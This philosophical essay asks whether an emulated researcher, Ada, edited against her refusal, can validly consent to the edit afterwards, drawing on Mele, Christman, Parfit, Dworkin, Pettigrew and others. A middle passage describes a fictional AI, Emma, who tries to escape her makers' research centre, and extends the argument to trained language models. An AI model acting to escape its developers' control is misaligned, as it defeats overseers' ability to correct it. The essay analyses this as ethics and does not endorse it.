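The case that historical theorists cite most often closely resembles Ada's. Alfred Mele imagined two equally talented philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. Beth cares about many things more than philosophy, for reasons she has examined over many years, and she believes that long days in the office would ruin her life. Their dean wants her to be more like Ann. When persuasion fails, he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and erase the ones that compete with them.

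Beth is surprised that she loves working and that her friends now bore her a little. She decides that her old life must have become dull without her noticing. When she reflects carefully on her values, she finds that her new way of life fully fits them.

Mele argues that Ann pursues her philosophy freely and Beth, it seems, does not, yet their present minds match in every respect that matters on a structural account. The difference must therefore lie in how they came to be that way. As McKenna reports it, the condition Mele draws from such cases is roughly that a person does not act freely on a value if she cannot shed it and if she acquired it through coercive means that bypassed her ability to assess, endorse and sustain it. Mele requires only that nobody instilled her values in this way, so she need not have chosen them.

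Ada's preference for work fails this condition. The edit changed her simulated neurons and gave her nothing to assess, and she cannot bring back the old attachment by deciding to. Unlike Beth, she knows what happened, but she learned of it only after the change.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza require more than the absence of brainwashing. A person must also have taken responsibility, at some earlier time, for what moves her to act, by coming to see herself, on good evidence, as a fair target for praise and blame. Time therefore matters on their account, though it does not on Frankfurt's. Ada has done nothing to make her new values her own on the day after the edit, but perhaps she has after ten years of acting on them and answering for the results. That might make her responsible for the life she now leads, though she would have taken responsibility using the outlook the edit gave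 her.

Structural theorists have to explain why Beth's case troubles us so much. One explanation, which McKenna takes from Nomy Arpaly, is that the dean wronged Beth terribly by robbing her of the character she had made for herself, and our anger about that may lead us to think she is now unfree. McKenna adds that Ann is responsible for having become so industrious and Beth is not, which is a real difference even if both now work freely.

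If Arpaly is right, Ada may be as free as anyone, and we react to the case as we do because the laboratory did something terrible to her. Her freedom afterwards would not make what the laboratory did less terrible.

### Christman's test

Unlike Mele's condition, John Christman's test takes into account what the person herself thinks about her past. A woman may realise that she became a lawyer because her father only praised her when she won an argument. Christman thinks it matters whether she is unbothered and goes on enjoying the law, or the discovery spoils it for her.

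Christman set out the test in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), and Mele (1993) quotes its conditions in *History and Personal Autonomy*. On this test, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she paid attention to how it developed and did not resist, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

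Ada fails this version, because her refusal is as clear a sign as anyone could want that she would have resisted.

Christman later asked a different question in *The Politics of Persons* (2009), quoted in Quante's *Autonomous by default* (2012): how would a person respond if she reflected at length, and without distortion, on the history of one of her basic values? She is autonomous if she would not be alienated from the value and is competent to act on it and think critically about it. Being alienated from it means feeling and judging that it has no place in any acceptable story of her life.

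The edited Ada could well pass this test. She can say without discomfort that she arranged everything around her family for years, that the laboratory then changed her without her permission, and that she now does the best work she has ever done. She may even think that the laboratory behaved badly and still pass.

In ordinary life it seldom matters which version we use. People's values usually change slowly, so the person who could have resisted a new desire has much the same outlook as the person who later looks back on it. But an edit can change Ada's outlook overnight. Whether her approval counts then depends on the earlier Ada's judgment under the 1991 version, and seems to depend on the edited Ada's judgment under the 2009 version.

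A defender of Christman could say that the later version is stricter than this, because the story has to suit a person's identity over time, and Ada's includes the woman who refused. But someone has to judge whether the story is acceptable, and only the edited Ada is still running.

Quante also objects that Christman does not make clear whether any alienation defeats autonomy or only the deep kind, in which a person vehemently rejects part of herself. Suppose Ada feels a twinge whenever she comes across a recording of her daughters. If any alienation is enough, the twinge counts against her new values, but most people's mixed feelings about their jobs would then count against their autonomy too. If only deep alienation is enough, as Quante thinks Christman must mean, almost any edit that isn't disastrous will pass.

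### How an edit could disable the test

Christman's test relies on the person's own reflection, so an editor might interfere with that reflection. The crudest way would be to make her unable or unwilling to think about where her values came from. Bradley and Saad describe something like this in their story of Emma, whose makers give her a strong aversion to reflecting on her own values. Christman's conditions deal with such cases because they don't count a person's lack of resistance if it depends on inhibited reflection.

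An editor could also supply a false history. Beth thinks she tired of her old life, and if she reflected on that history she would find nothing to object to. Christman's later version requires an adequate description of the history, so someone would have to tell her about the dean first. The test is useful here, since a Beth who is content only because she does not know what happened may be horrified when she finds out.

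An edit that changes how a person feels about the origins of her values is much harder to deal with. Suppose the laboratory also made Ada slightly less interested in where her values came from. She could read the full record of the edit, think about it for a month with a clear head, and conclude that she does not care. Nothing has inhibited her reflection or deceived her, yet her earlier self would have found this conclusion appalling.

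Christman could call the new indifference a distorting factor, but he would then need a way to tell distortion from a change of mind, since plenty of people who haven't been tampered with care little about the origins of their values. If we call Ada's indifference a distortion because an edit produced it, we are judging it by its origin alone, as Mele's condition does, and her reflection adds nothing. The edit could have made her indifferent without the laboratory intending it. Her old attachment was her main reason for objecting to the way the edit happened, so weakening the attachment also weakened the objection.

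So failing the test is more informative than passing it. If Ada learned the full history and was horrified, we would have good reason to think her earlier approval counted for little. If she stayed calm, we would learn less, because the edit could have produced that calm.

Another approach is to ignore how Ada's preference was formed and consider what could still change her mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes accounts on which people govern themselves only if their motives respond to a wide enough range of reasons. We could tell the edited Ada that her younger daughter has hardly slept since the calls became monthly. If this might lead her to call more often, her new preference is at least open to correction. If it could not move her at all, there is a problem with her preference that Frankfurt's account does not cover.

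Even this check depends on whether a person's reasons come from what she cares about, which is disputed. If they do, the edit removed some of Ada's reasons to call, and she is responding correctly to those that remain. If her daughter's distress is a reason regardless of what Ada cares about, she may now be partly unable to recognize it. The board would have to take a side before it could say whether she had passed.

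### The reply from upbringing

Structural theorists have a good reply to this suspicion of origins, which is that nobody chooses the upbringing that first shapes their values. A child who grows up among musicians may love music all her life, though nobody asked her permission or gave her arguments for it. Frankfurt defended his view by saying that circumstances beyond our control inevitably make us who we are, and he thought it irrelevant whether those circumstances include a deliberate manipulator. Christman himself grants in *Autonomy and Personal History* that no one is self-made.

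Historical theorists cannot reply that upbringing is always harmless. In B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two*, the founder of a community conditions its members from childhood to want only what they can have. The members do as they like and are pleased with themselves, and the founder calls the community the freest place on earth. McKenna quotes the philosopher Robert Kane, who thinks these people lack free will in a deeper sense because someone else created their purposes. If Kane is right, an upbringing can be as bad as an edit.

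But a historical theorist does not have to treat all upbringings alike. Most parents teach children to ask questions as well as to follow rules, and most children meet people who live differently, so they can use what they learn in one place to criticise what they learned in another. If a person's education left her unable to question her own attitudes, many philosophers would say that her teachers governed her. The distinction is one of degree, and some families will be impossible to classify, but we can usually tell a religious household from a cult.

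McKenna defends the structural view with the example of a woman who had no upbringing. A god creates Suzie Instant as a thirty-year-old with false memories of a childhood. In another world, Suzie Normal develops from a zygote and reaches exactly the same state of mind after thirty years. Suppose each has to choose between finishing an article and going to her sister's wedding, and chooses the article. If Suzie Normal chooses freely, McKenna finds it arbitrary to deny that Suzie Instant does too, merely because her causes took a moment instead of thirty years. And if Suzie Instant can be free without any history, perhaps Beth is free despite her history. McKenna offers this as a way to keep the structural view defensible and doesn't claim that it settles the dispute.

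The example shows that a person can lack a history and still be free. But the god did not have to remove anyone's values to create Suzie Instant, whereas the dean erased Beth's because they stood in his way. Even if the two women are now equally free, only Beth has lost something. This difference matters a great deal when people make minds that approve of what is done with them.

### Emma and manufactured consent

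In Bradley and Saad's example, an invented company called OpenMind builds Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. At first she is an average of them, with little coherence and probably no beliefs or desires. As she develops, the company tests her values in virtual situations. When she chooses wrongly, it erases her memory of the test and adjusts her. It makes certain thoughts frightening until she stops having them. It also tries different learning histories until one leaves her deeply holding the approved values and feeling that they are authentically hers.

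The company therefore selected for that feeling. Emma would meet Frankfurt's condition if she stood wholeheartedly behind her values, and the company has good reason to make sure she does. Bradley and Saad call this brainwashing. They give four reasons to doubt that OpenMind could excuse its treatment of Emma by getting her consent.

One difficulty is that the company has to engineer her consent before she can give it, so it does the engineering without her consent. The same is true of Ada, and Chwang's defence of later consent did not solve this difficulty.

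Emma's consent would also be uninformed. OpenMind needs to know how she would behave if she were free, so it lets her think she has escaped and hides that some of her relationships are illusions. Telling her the truth would spoil the tests. This objection does not apply to Ada, because an enhancement does not depend on deceiving the person who receives it, and her laboratory can show her a complete record of what it changed.

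Bradley and Saad also find something dubious in engineering a person's consent to treatment that would normally harm her severely and is not mainly for her benefit. They think this calls for better evidence that the consent is genuine. Similarly, in medicine we already want much stronger evidence of informed consent from someone giving a kidney to a stranger than from a patient having a routine procedure for her own good.

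Finally, Emma's mind changes drastically during the process, so her consent at one stage does not guarantee that she would consent at another. This is a minor worry if the laboratory edits Ada only once. But if it improves her every few months, it would have to ask her each time, and each answer would come from a mind that the previous edit had produced.

The objection about the standard of proof applies most directly to enhancement, because OpenMind changes Emma mainly to make her safe and useful to other people. A clinic might instead remove a fear of open spaces from an emulation who wants to lose it, only to help him. That would be closer to the routine procedure than to the kidney donation, and a board could reasonably ask for less proof that he agreed. But the laboratory edited Ada to get more research out of her, so her case is still close to Emma's even if the edit is called an enhancement.

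Even a real benefit might not cancel the wrong. Bradley and Saad quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who says that if he punched a colleague in the nose, he could not justify it by pointing out that he had once helped her get a large pay rise. Even if he later gave her something she considered worth a punch in the nose, he would still have wronged her. Bradley and Saad also object to a company choosing which of a person's capacities to strengthen. They regard this as a minor variation on the wrong of stunting her, because in both cases someone else decides what she will be able to do.

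### Minds made to approve of their role

OpenMind might try to avoid the problem by making Emma want her work from the start. The philosopher Steve Petersen has defended creating minds like this. He imagines a "Person-o-matic", a machine that makes artificial people to order, and argues that we may use it to make people who want above all to serve us. On his view, serving would give them what they most want, and nobody would have taken another life away from them. A servant who wished he had been a poet would be a different person from the one the machine made.

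Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza test this thought with Sun Probe, a conscious scientific instrument that wants to dive into the sun and send back what it learns. Sun Probe knows that its makers gave it this wish and is delighted that they did. It believes that its mission freely expresses its deepest values. It seems to pass the 2009 version of Christman's test easily, since it knows where its values came from and affirms them.

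Schwitzgebel and Garza still object to some probes of this kind. If a Sun Probe gladly died for a trivial mission, such as settling a small question about solar wind, it would lack self-respect, and its makers would have done wrong in creating it that way. Bradley and Saad apply this objection to the copies of Emma that exist only so that OpenMind can test her. They add that makers of willing servants may also do wrong by giving them no chance to reflect on their values and change them. If a servant had that chance and came to dislike the work, her original enthusiasm would no longer excuse anyone.

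Adam Bales objects more generally that designing beings with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy. The servants had no earlier wishes to override, so the violation must involve one person shaping another's will for his own benefit. Petersen's defenders can reply that parents also shape their children's wills. But few parents would try to guarantee that a child wants above all to do their laundry, and we would think badly of any who did.

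### Creating values and overwriting them

Someone who accepts Petersen's argument might think it also excuses Ada's laboratory. If it is permissible to create a researcher who loves long days and hardly thinks of home, it may seem permissible to turn Ada into one. The result would be the same, and each researcher would approve of it.

The comparison fails because Ada already existed. The created researcher can't complain that the laboratory deprived him of a different life, because without its intervention he would not have existed. Ada had a life that would have gone on without the edit, and the laboratory weakened her hold on it. Her resemblance to him doesn't justify the edit, just as a builder can't justify replacing someone's larger house with a small one by pointing to an identical small house built on an empty plot.

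Overwriting also weakens approval as evidence. Ada's contentment conflicts with her earlier refusal, which gives us a reason to doubt her approval even if we completely trust the created researcher's. His contentment is the only judgment of his life, because he had no earlier self to make another.

Bradley and Saad think Emma differs from Sun Probe in this respect. Her makers cannot write in her values at the start, so they have to cultivate them through long training. At first there is nobody whose values they could overwrite, but later there clearly is. Once she can think coherently, Emma says she would prefer to leave the research centre, and she tries to escape. If she starts to believe that humans should not dominate artificial minds, the company deletes the belief. At some point during training, the company stops creating a mind and starts overwriting one, though no single adjustment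 marks the change.

Trained language models raise a similar question, and Bradley and Saad extend their argument to the successors of present systems, which they think have a non-negligible chance of having moral interests. A model that has only learned to predict text can imitate many writers and has no settled outlook, rather like the early Emma. Further training gives it a more consistent character and a tendency to speak well of that character, so its agreement with its training is weak evidence that the training was right. Anthropic acknowledged this in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, writing that training on the document shapes Claude's endorsement of it and that the company therefore does not treat that endorsement as strong evidence that it got things right. It also asked to know where Claude disagrees, which makes sense because an objection that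 survives training in the opposite direction is more informative than agreement. The comparison with Ada is limited, since a model in training has no earlier life like hers to lose.

### If Ada had asked for the edit

People sometimes choose to have their own values overwritten. Suppose Ada, like Elster's Stoic, had planned the change herself and, after a year's thought, asked the laboratory to make it. The edit would still have acted directly on her neurons, but it would have carried out a decision she had reached by her own reasoning.

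McKenna argues that every theory of responsibility, including Frankfurt's, has to make room for cases like this. A man who chooses to get drunk and drive is responsible for the crash, even if he could no longer control the car. He would not be responsible if someone had force-fed him two bottles of tequila and put him behind the wheel, though he would be just as drunk. Ulysses could not leave the mast while the sirens sang, but he listened freely in a derivative sense, because he had freely arranged to be tied there. Ada would likewise have her new values because of something she did, and a historical theorist could accept them as hers.

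Her approval would still be poor evidence that she had chosen well, because the edit would have weakened the attachment that might have made her regret it, just as it did in the case where she refused. If people who ask for such an edit are nearly always glad of it afterwards, whether or not it was good for them, their gladness is no evidence of whether the next person should ask for one.

Approval can also be good evidence when a change bypassed the person's reasoning. A technician who removes a ringing from someone's ears without asking has done this. But the person would complain if the ringing were still there, so the person's thanks are good evidence that the repair worked. Frankfurt, Mele and Christman disagree about when an attitude is a person's own. To use Ada's approval as evidence, the board also has to find out whether she could still have disapproved if the edit had gone badly.

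## Whether the earlier self or the edited self should decide

The earlier Ada refused the edit, but the edited Ada is glad it was made. Both remember accurately and reason well, so the board cannot dismiss either as confused. If Harman is right that reasonable preferences can change over time, it is possible that neither is mistaken. The board still has to decide whose verdict has authority and what it has authority over.

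### The Russian nobleman

*Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who expects to inherit vast estates. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist, and of the man asking for her consent as only his later self.

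In middle age the husband becomes cynical and asks his wife to revoke the document. Parfit thinks she might well feel bound to refuse. Normally the person to whom we made a promise can release us from it. A smoker who made you promise to withhold cigarettes can't release you by begging for one, because addiction clouds his judgement, but the husband's judgement isn't clouded. If his wife is still bound, it must be because she made her promise, in some sense, to someone else, the young man he used to be, who is no longer there to release her.

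This way of thinking fits what Parfit calls the Complex View of personal identity, which compares a person's survival to a nation's. Once people knew how far the Norman Conquest had changed England's population and political system, there was nothing more to find out about whether it was still the same nation. Similarly, a person's survival consists in bodily and psychological continuity, and Parfit thinks that only the psychological part matters morally. Memories, intentions and character traits connect the parts of a life more or less strongly, and where the connections are weak, we may find it natural to speak of earlier and later selves. On the opposing Simple View, identity is a further fact that holds completely or not at all, so the cynic is just as much her husband as the socialist was.

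Parfit quotes a passage from Proust that fits the earlier Ada's situation. The narrator dreads losing the people he loves, and dreads even more that he may come "not to feel it as a grief at all". He thinks this would be a real death of the self, even though another self would follow.

Suppose the laboratory had promised Ada never to weaken her attachment to her family. By Parfit's reasoning, the edited Ada might be unable to release it from that promise. The laboratory is also in a worse position than the nobleman's wife, because she did nothing to change her husband's mind. For the two cases to match, she would have to want the land for herself, slip him a drug that made him give up his socialist beliefs, and then point out that he had released her from her promise.

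Many readers admire the young man's generosity, so the example may make them more sympathetic to earlier selves than they should be. In a reversed version, a young landowner despises the peasants and makes his wife promise never to let him give them anything. Twenty years later a famine softens him, and he asks her to let him open the granaries. Few people would want her to hold him to his earlier wishes. An earlier self therefore does not have authority merely because it came first. But the original case suggests that a sane person's change of mind may not cancel everything that others owed to the person he used to be.

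### A contented patient with dementia

Doctors face a similar conflict when a patient with dementia seems happy but once signed a document refusing treatment. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease. She enjoyed reading mysteries, although her place in the book jumped around from day to day, and a medical student who visited her thought her one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin imagined that Margo, while still competent, had signed a directive refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness other than Alzheimer's. He asked what doctors should do if she then caught pneumonia that they could easily cure.

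Dworkin distinguished people's "experiential" interests in things they enjoy, such as good food or a walk, from their "critical" interests in making their lives good by their own convictions, for instance by being close to their children. He thought that respect for autonomy protects a person's ability to shape her whole life by such convictions. In his view, Margo can no longer form or revise them, so her earlier decision against treatment still stands. He allowed that there might be other good reasons to treat her, but held that doing so would violate her autonomy.

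In a 1995 reply, the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser doubted that most people plan their lives as a coherent whole, since many take things a day at a time. She also pointed out that people who sign directives may know little about living with dementia. When a patient refuses treatment at the bedside, a doctor can correct her misunderstandings, but someone can sign a directive years ahead without discussing it with anyone. Dresser thought that Margo's present interest in a life she enjoys should count for more than a conviction she no longer has, since the Margo who has pneumonia is the one who will live or die.

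Dworkin's argument for letting the earlier self decide depends on Margo's incapacity, so it does not apply to Ada, even though her closeness to her family is a clear example of a critical interest. Competent people may revise their convictions, and on his view a new competent decision replaces the old one. The edited Ada is competent, so she now has authority over her own future. That does not excuse the edit, because when the laboratory made it, Ada's latest competent decision was her refusal.

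Dresser's worry about ignorance hardly applies to the earlier Ada, who had a fair idea of what she was refusing. Dresser's concern for the present patient is also a reason to protect the edited Ada, since restoring the saved state would take away a life she enjoys.

### Binding oneself in advance

Some psychiatric patients make arrangements much like the nobleman's. A woman with bipolar disorder may know from experience that she refuses help and spends her savings when she is manic, and that she is horrified afterwards. While she is well, she can sign a self-binding directive, also called a Ulysses contract, which asks her doctors to admit her to hospital during the next episode even if she objects.

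The woman supports such a directive before her manic episode and expects to be glad of the treatment afterwards, so she refuses it only while manic. But Ada's edit is permanent, and she will not return to her old outlook unless someone restores it. A directive that bound the edited Ada would therefore have only the earlier Ada's support, as the nobleman's document had only the young man's.

Sun argues that people cannot give irrevocable consent to what others do to their bodies. Her main example comes from a video that went viral in 2013. Jessica was about to swing into a canyon on a rope, and had told her boyfriend, Clayton, to push her if she could not bring herself to jump. On the edge she was terrified and repeatedly told him not to push her. He promised he wouldn't, then pushed her anyway. She later said she was glad. Sun thinks Clayton still wronged her, because she had withdrawn her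 consent.

Sun gives two arguments against irrevocable consent. The first is that it is a kind of uninformed consent. You may know everything about a dress you are trying on and still be in no position to agree to wear it, unaltered, to a gala in a year, because your body or taste may have changed by then. The second argument appeals to bodily integrity and would apply even to someone with perfect foresight. Sun understands bodily integrity as an interest in the body as the place where a person's experience meets the rest of the world. Someone in a panic may not be choosing autonomously, but she still experiences what others do to her as a violation. Sun concludes that we have no authority to deprive our future selves of the power to object.

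Letting a later refusal override earlier consent would make it harder for people to get help against their own weaknesses. Tom Dougherty imagines a patient who agrees to surgery without anaesthetic and then, in pain and fear, asks the surgeon to stop. Dougherty thinks the surgeon may carry on because the patient's state of mind has distorted the request, but Sun thinks that carrying on would wrong the patient. Sun accepts that a family may commit a suicidal relative to hospital despite her pleas if she had earlier asked them to, but thinks that they still infringe her bodily integrity and that it makes sense for them to feel guilty about it. On this view, such an earlier request, known as a self-binding directive, can help justify treatment but cannot turn the patient's refusal into consent.

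It is also unclear whether binding a later self reduces anyone's autonomy, a question that *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2021) raises but leaves open. Suppose I install an app that cuts off my social media after five minutes, because I know I will want thirty once I log on. The app removes the option I would have chosen at the time. If autonomy belongs to each self, my later self has lost some of it, but if it belongs to the whole person, I may have lost none, because I have steered my life in a way I mostly endorse.

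### What an earlier agreement would settle

Suppose Ada had agreed to the edit after long thought and with a full description of its effects. The laboratory would then have had her permission before making the edit, which later consent could not provide. If she had also decided that nine good hours of work were worth fewer evenings at home, there would be no earlier refusal to weigh against her later approval.

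Sun's condition would still require the laboratory to let Ada change her mind. She can't object while she is paused for an edit, so the operator should ask her again immediately before the pause. If the edit happens in stages and she refuses between two of them, the operator should stop, even if Ada said in advance to ignore a refusal. Sun writes only about bodies, and Ada has none, but the argument seems to cover Ada's simulated brain too, because that is where her experience meets the world.

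Ada's agreement to the edit would not commit the edited Ada to remaining edited. If she woke up appalled and asked to be restored to her saved state, the laboratory could hardly use the earlier Ada's instructions as a reason to refuse, since the edited Ada would be competent and the request would concern her own mind.

A trial period is hard to arrange because the edited person may refuse to be restored. Ada might agree to the edit only if the laboratory promised to restore her after a month, so that she could decide with her old values whether to continue, much as doctors may switch off a patient's brain stimulator before asking what the patient wants. But at the end of the month, the edited Ada might say that she would rather stay as she is. Someone like the nobleman's wife would keep the promise and restore her. On Dworkin's view, the edited Ada can cancel the arrangement because she is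 competent. On Sun's view, restoring her is a new intervention that needs her present consent. A laboratory that guarantees restoration is therefore promising to override a competent person if necessary, and should disclose this before anyone signs.

### Weighing the selves

Perhaps neither self should simply prevail. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, discuss three rules for people who expect their preferences to change. The simplest is to choose according to what you want at the time. Under this rule, the earlier Ada was right to refuse the edit, and the edited Ada is right to keep it. The board can use the rule to determine who may decide at each moment, but not to reach a single verdict on whether the edit was worthwhile.

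Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggested that people should consult their higher-order preferences by asking which preferences they would prefer to have. But the higher-order preferences may change too. The earlier Ada wanted to keep loving her family more than her work, and the edited Ada is glad that she doesn't, so they also disagree about which preferences to have.

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes a compromise. He had spent years trying to decide whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood would probably change what he valued. In a later account of the book, Pettigrew describes himself as a collective of selves with different values. He thinks that the self who has to choose should take a weighted average of what the various selves want, as a committee might. With only two selves, the rule is

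V = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂

Here u₁ and u₂ are the scores that the earlier and later selves give an option, and w₁ and w₂ are their weights, which add up to 1. Suppose the earlier Ada scores the edit at −6 and the edited Ada scores it at +8. With equal weights, V = 0.5 × (−6) + 0.5 × 8 = +1, which slightly favors the edit. If the earlier Ada has a weight of 0.7 and the edited Ada 0.3, V = −4.2 + 2.4 = −1.8, which counts against the edit.

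These scores must mean "better or worse than being left alone", or a total above zero would not favour the edit. Each score therefore compares two lives, and the board should look at the separate scores for each life, which might be as follows.

| | Life with the edit | Life without the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Scored by the earlier Ada | 1 | 7 |
| Scored by the edited Ada | 9 | 1 |

The differences are the −6 and +8 used above. But the edited Ada's score of 1 for the old life does not belong in the calculation. In *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), Krister Bykvist discussed a person who will wish he were single if he marries and wish he were married if he stays single. Bykvist argued that how you would feel about a life if you never led it has no bearing on whether you should choose it. If nobody edits Ada, the edited Ada who looks down on the evening calls will never exist. Her later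 self will be an unedited Ada, who presumably still gives the old life 7.

With equal weights, the life with the edit now scores (1 + 9) ÷ 2 = 5, and the life without it scores (7 + 7) ÷ 2 = 7. The life with the edit was ahead by 1 and is now behind by 2. It would score higher only if the earlier Ada's weight were below a quarter. As Strohmaier and Messerli note, Pettigrew also excludes attitudes that a person would have only in a different possible life. Pettigrew's example is Aneri, who is choosing between the police and a job in conservation. She scores police work at 3 and conservation at 5, but joining the police would change her values until she scored police work at 10. As an officer she would score conservation at only 1, but that score is excluded because she would not hold that attitude in the life where she chose conservation. She should join the police if her present self's weight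 is less than 5/7.

Ada's approval compares her present life with the life she left, but by this reasoning her current view of the life she left is irrelevant. The board therefore has another reason to ask how much she values her present life. It should compare her answer with how good the unedited life would have been for someone who still loved it.

Pettigrew meant the rule for people making choices about their own lives, but has since drawn on it to look for a better test of nudges than later approval. This extends the rule to choices that governments make for other people. The laboratory might want to use it in the same way, but a favourable total would only have given Ada a reason to accept the edit, and she had refused it.

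### Where the weights come from

Pettigrew thinks that rationality itself puts few limits on the weights. According to Strohmaier and Messerli, he is sympathetic to giving more weight to selves that are more closely connected to the self who is choosing. Shared memories, beliefs and values strengthen the connection. The edited Ada has her predecessor's memories but has lost her main attachment, so the earlier Ada could reasonably have given her a low weight, such as 0.3.

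The edited Ada can reason the same way. If she applies the rule today, the earlier Ada is the distant self, and the weights may be reversed. The original scores then give 0.3 × (−6) + 0.7 × 8 = +3.8. Both women have followed the same rule and reached opposite verdicts. To get a single answer, the board has to decide whose point of view sets the weights, which the rule was supposed to settle.

Weighting each self's judgment by how long that self lasts would avoid this, but an emulation might run for centuries after an edit. Almost any lasting change would then count as acceptable if the edited self liked it.

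Many philosophers would give the wishes of past selves no weight. Richard Brandt thought it strange to decide what to do now because of what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew replies with the case of Blandine, who wanted for years to be a musician. She gave up time with her friends to practise, and she studied hard at school so that she could support herself. Then she suddenly lost interest in music and wanted to study physics. Her place at university depends on work that her earlier selves did for the sake of music. Pettigrew thinks she may reasonably give their wishes some weight, as a granddaughter might honour the wishes of a grandmother who had made sacrifices for her.

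One objection is that the grandmother kept her values until she died, whereas Blandine abandoned hers. Pettigrew answers that each of Blandine's past selves also kept its values for as long as it existed. The objection does not apply to Ada, because she never abandoned her attachment but had it weakened by the laboratory. She also relies on the skills her earlier self worked to acquire, so she has a reason to ring home more often than she feels like.

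It is less clear that doing so would be good for her. Choo (2025), in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, argues that getting what we want does not benefit us if we stopped wanting it before it came. For example, Gary longs to live in Japan at twenty-one but no longer cares by the time his employer sends him there at thirty. It seems wrong to say that the posting benefits him because of his old wish. Yet Choo thinks that a present wish about the past can benefit us if it is fulfilled. Helen takes up singing seriously at fifty and hopes that she sang well at student karaoke nights. If she did, that is good for her now, even though she did not care at the time.

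On this view, the edited Ada doesn't benefit from having her evening call restored just because she used to want it, but her present wish to have been edited is already satisfied. The view therefore always favors the later self. It may correctly describe when people benefit, but if it were used to decide between selves, an operator could exploit it by deleting any wish that was about to become inconvenient.

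A parallel dispute concerns the reasons you will have in the future. David Sobel holds that if you will later have a reason to get something, you already have a reason to help bring it about. This seems right about future agony, which most of us think we should try to prevent even if we don't care about it today. Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, thinks that future reasons count only sometimes. Suppose you will one day lose all your intellectual interests and live for money, a life that has no appeal for you now. It is hard to believe that you must start working towards that person's fortune. The fact that this person will be you does not show that you must. Your birthday in ten years will be yours too, but you have no reason to celebrate it today. If Shemmer is right, the earlier Ada could count relief from pain in an edit's favour and still give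 no weight to a future taste for long working days.

### Whether the scores share a scale

Even with agreed weights, the board could add −6 to +8 only if both selves were using the same units. Decision theorists usually measure how much someone values an outcome by the risks she would take for it. They give numbers to the best and worst outcomes she can think of, then find the gamble between those two that she considers exactly as good as the outcome in question. But the numbers at the ends are arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. If we halved all of the edited Ada's scores, they would describe her choices just as well. Her +8 would become +4, and with equal weights the total would fall from +1 to −1, reversing the verdict without any change in either Ada.

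Pettigrew considers several ways to fix a common scale. One is to set each self's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1. But then a man could raise the value of his lemon ice cream just by imagining an outcome worse than any he had considered before. The rule would also treat an emulation whose edit had left her only mildly interested in everything as if she cared as passionately as her earlier self.

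The economist John Harsanyi proposed asking someone to imagine being each person and say which position she would rather be in. Pettigrew doubts that people can always do this across a large change in their own values. For example, the edited Ada may be unable to feel what the calls home used to mean to her.

Pettigrew's own solution requires less. The later self compares the size of a change in her values with how strongly she used to prefer one option to another. For example, we might ask Ada whether her liking for a nine-hour day has grown by about as much as she once preferred a call home to an evening alone. Two such comparisons, made about complete outcomes, would be enough to put both selves' values on one scale.

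This still relies on memory. Strohmaier and Messerli point out that mothers remember that childbirth was painful but often cannot recall how the pain felt, and that people also misremember how much they valued an experience. Ada has a further handicap because the edit weakened the feeling whose former strength she has to estimate. Her saved state could report that feeling accurately, but it has never had the new one.

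### If the edited self is a different person

On Parfit's Complex View, the board can describe how Ada has changed without deciding whether she is "really" the same person. She is closely connected to her earlier self by her memory and skills, but much less closely by her attachments and plans.

Suppose a far larger edit also replaces Ada's memories, humour and ambitions, and the resulting mind says that she is delighted. If she is a different person, the laboratory has ended Ada's life and started another person's instead of enhancing Ada. Her approval is then a third party's, and she cannot forgive the laboratory on Ada's behalf, just as a man who inherits a house after a murder cannot pardon the murderer. Her delight also doesn't show that the edit was good for Ada, because Ada is no longer there to benefit.

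But if the edited emulation is someone else, Ada's refusal has no authority over her either. Ada could refuse to let the laboratory alter her own mind, but she could not decide whether another person should go on living. Overwriting the edited emulation to bring Ada back would destroy a person who has done nothing wrong. Critics of advance directives have raised the same problem about severe dementia, arguing that if too little connects the patient with the person who signed, the directive concerns somebody else's treatment.

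The nobleman's earlier and later selves could not exist at the same time, but the laboratory can start Ada's saved state as a second emulation and leave the edited one running. This would let both selves continue, though both would remember marrying Ada's husband, who would then have two wives.

Most edits would fall well short of replacing a person, and for these it is more useful to think of identity as a matter of degree. Parfit suggests that we can plausibly give a morally important fact less weight when it holds to a lesser degree. He applies this to an old convict who has little in common with the young man who committed the crime, and who may deserve less punishment for it, much as an accomplice may deserve less than the main offender. An edited self's power to forgive what others did to her earlier self might likewise shrink as her connections to that earlier self weaken. An emulation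 edited only to be less tired after lunch could forgive the technician almost entirely on her own behalf, while Ada could speak for her earlier self only in part.

Parfit thinks that the Complex View makes such claims more plausible, not that it entails them. Someone who holds the Simple View can reply that the edited Ada is fully Ada and can forgive whatever anyone did to her. But she would still be forgiving the laboratory for ignoring a refusal that was just as fully her own.

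## What patients say after compulsory psychiatric treatment

Nobody can yet ask an edited emulation what it thinks of having been overruled, but psychiatrists can ask their patients. Doctors throughout the world detain and treat some people with severe mental illness against their will, and some of these patients later say that the doctors were right. Like Ada, they had refused, and the treatment may have changed their answer by acting on their brains.

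### Stone's "thank you" theory

In a 1975 book, Alan Stone, a professor of law and psychiatry at Harvard, based a theory of detention on such changes of mind. Many American laws at the time allowed hospitals to detain only people a doctor judged dangerous to themselves or others. Stone doubted that psychiatrists could predict danger, and thought that a strict version of this rule would release the patients hospitals could treat and keep the ones they couldn't. He wanted to leave dangerous behaviour to the criminal law and have hospitals detain people only if they stood to benefit. *Mental Health and Law* (Peele, 1976), a review named after the book, describes Stone's test as whether a former patient, "after recovering his rationality", would thank the doctors for locking him up and treating him against his will.

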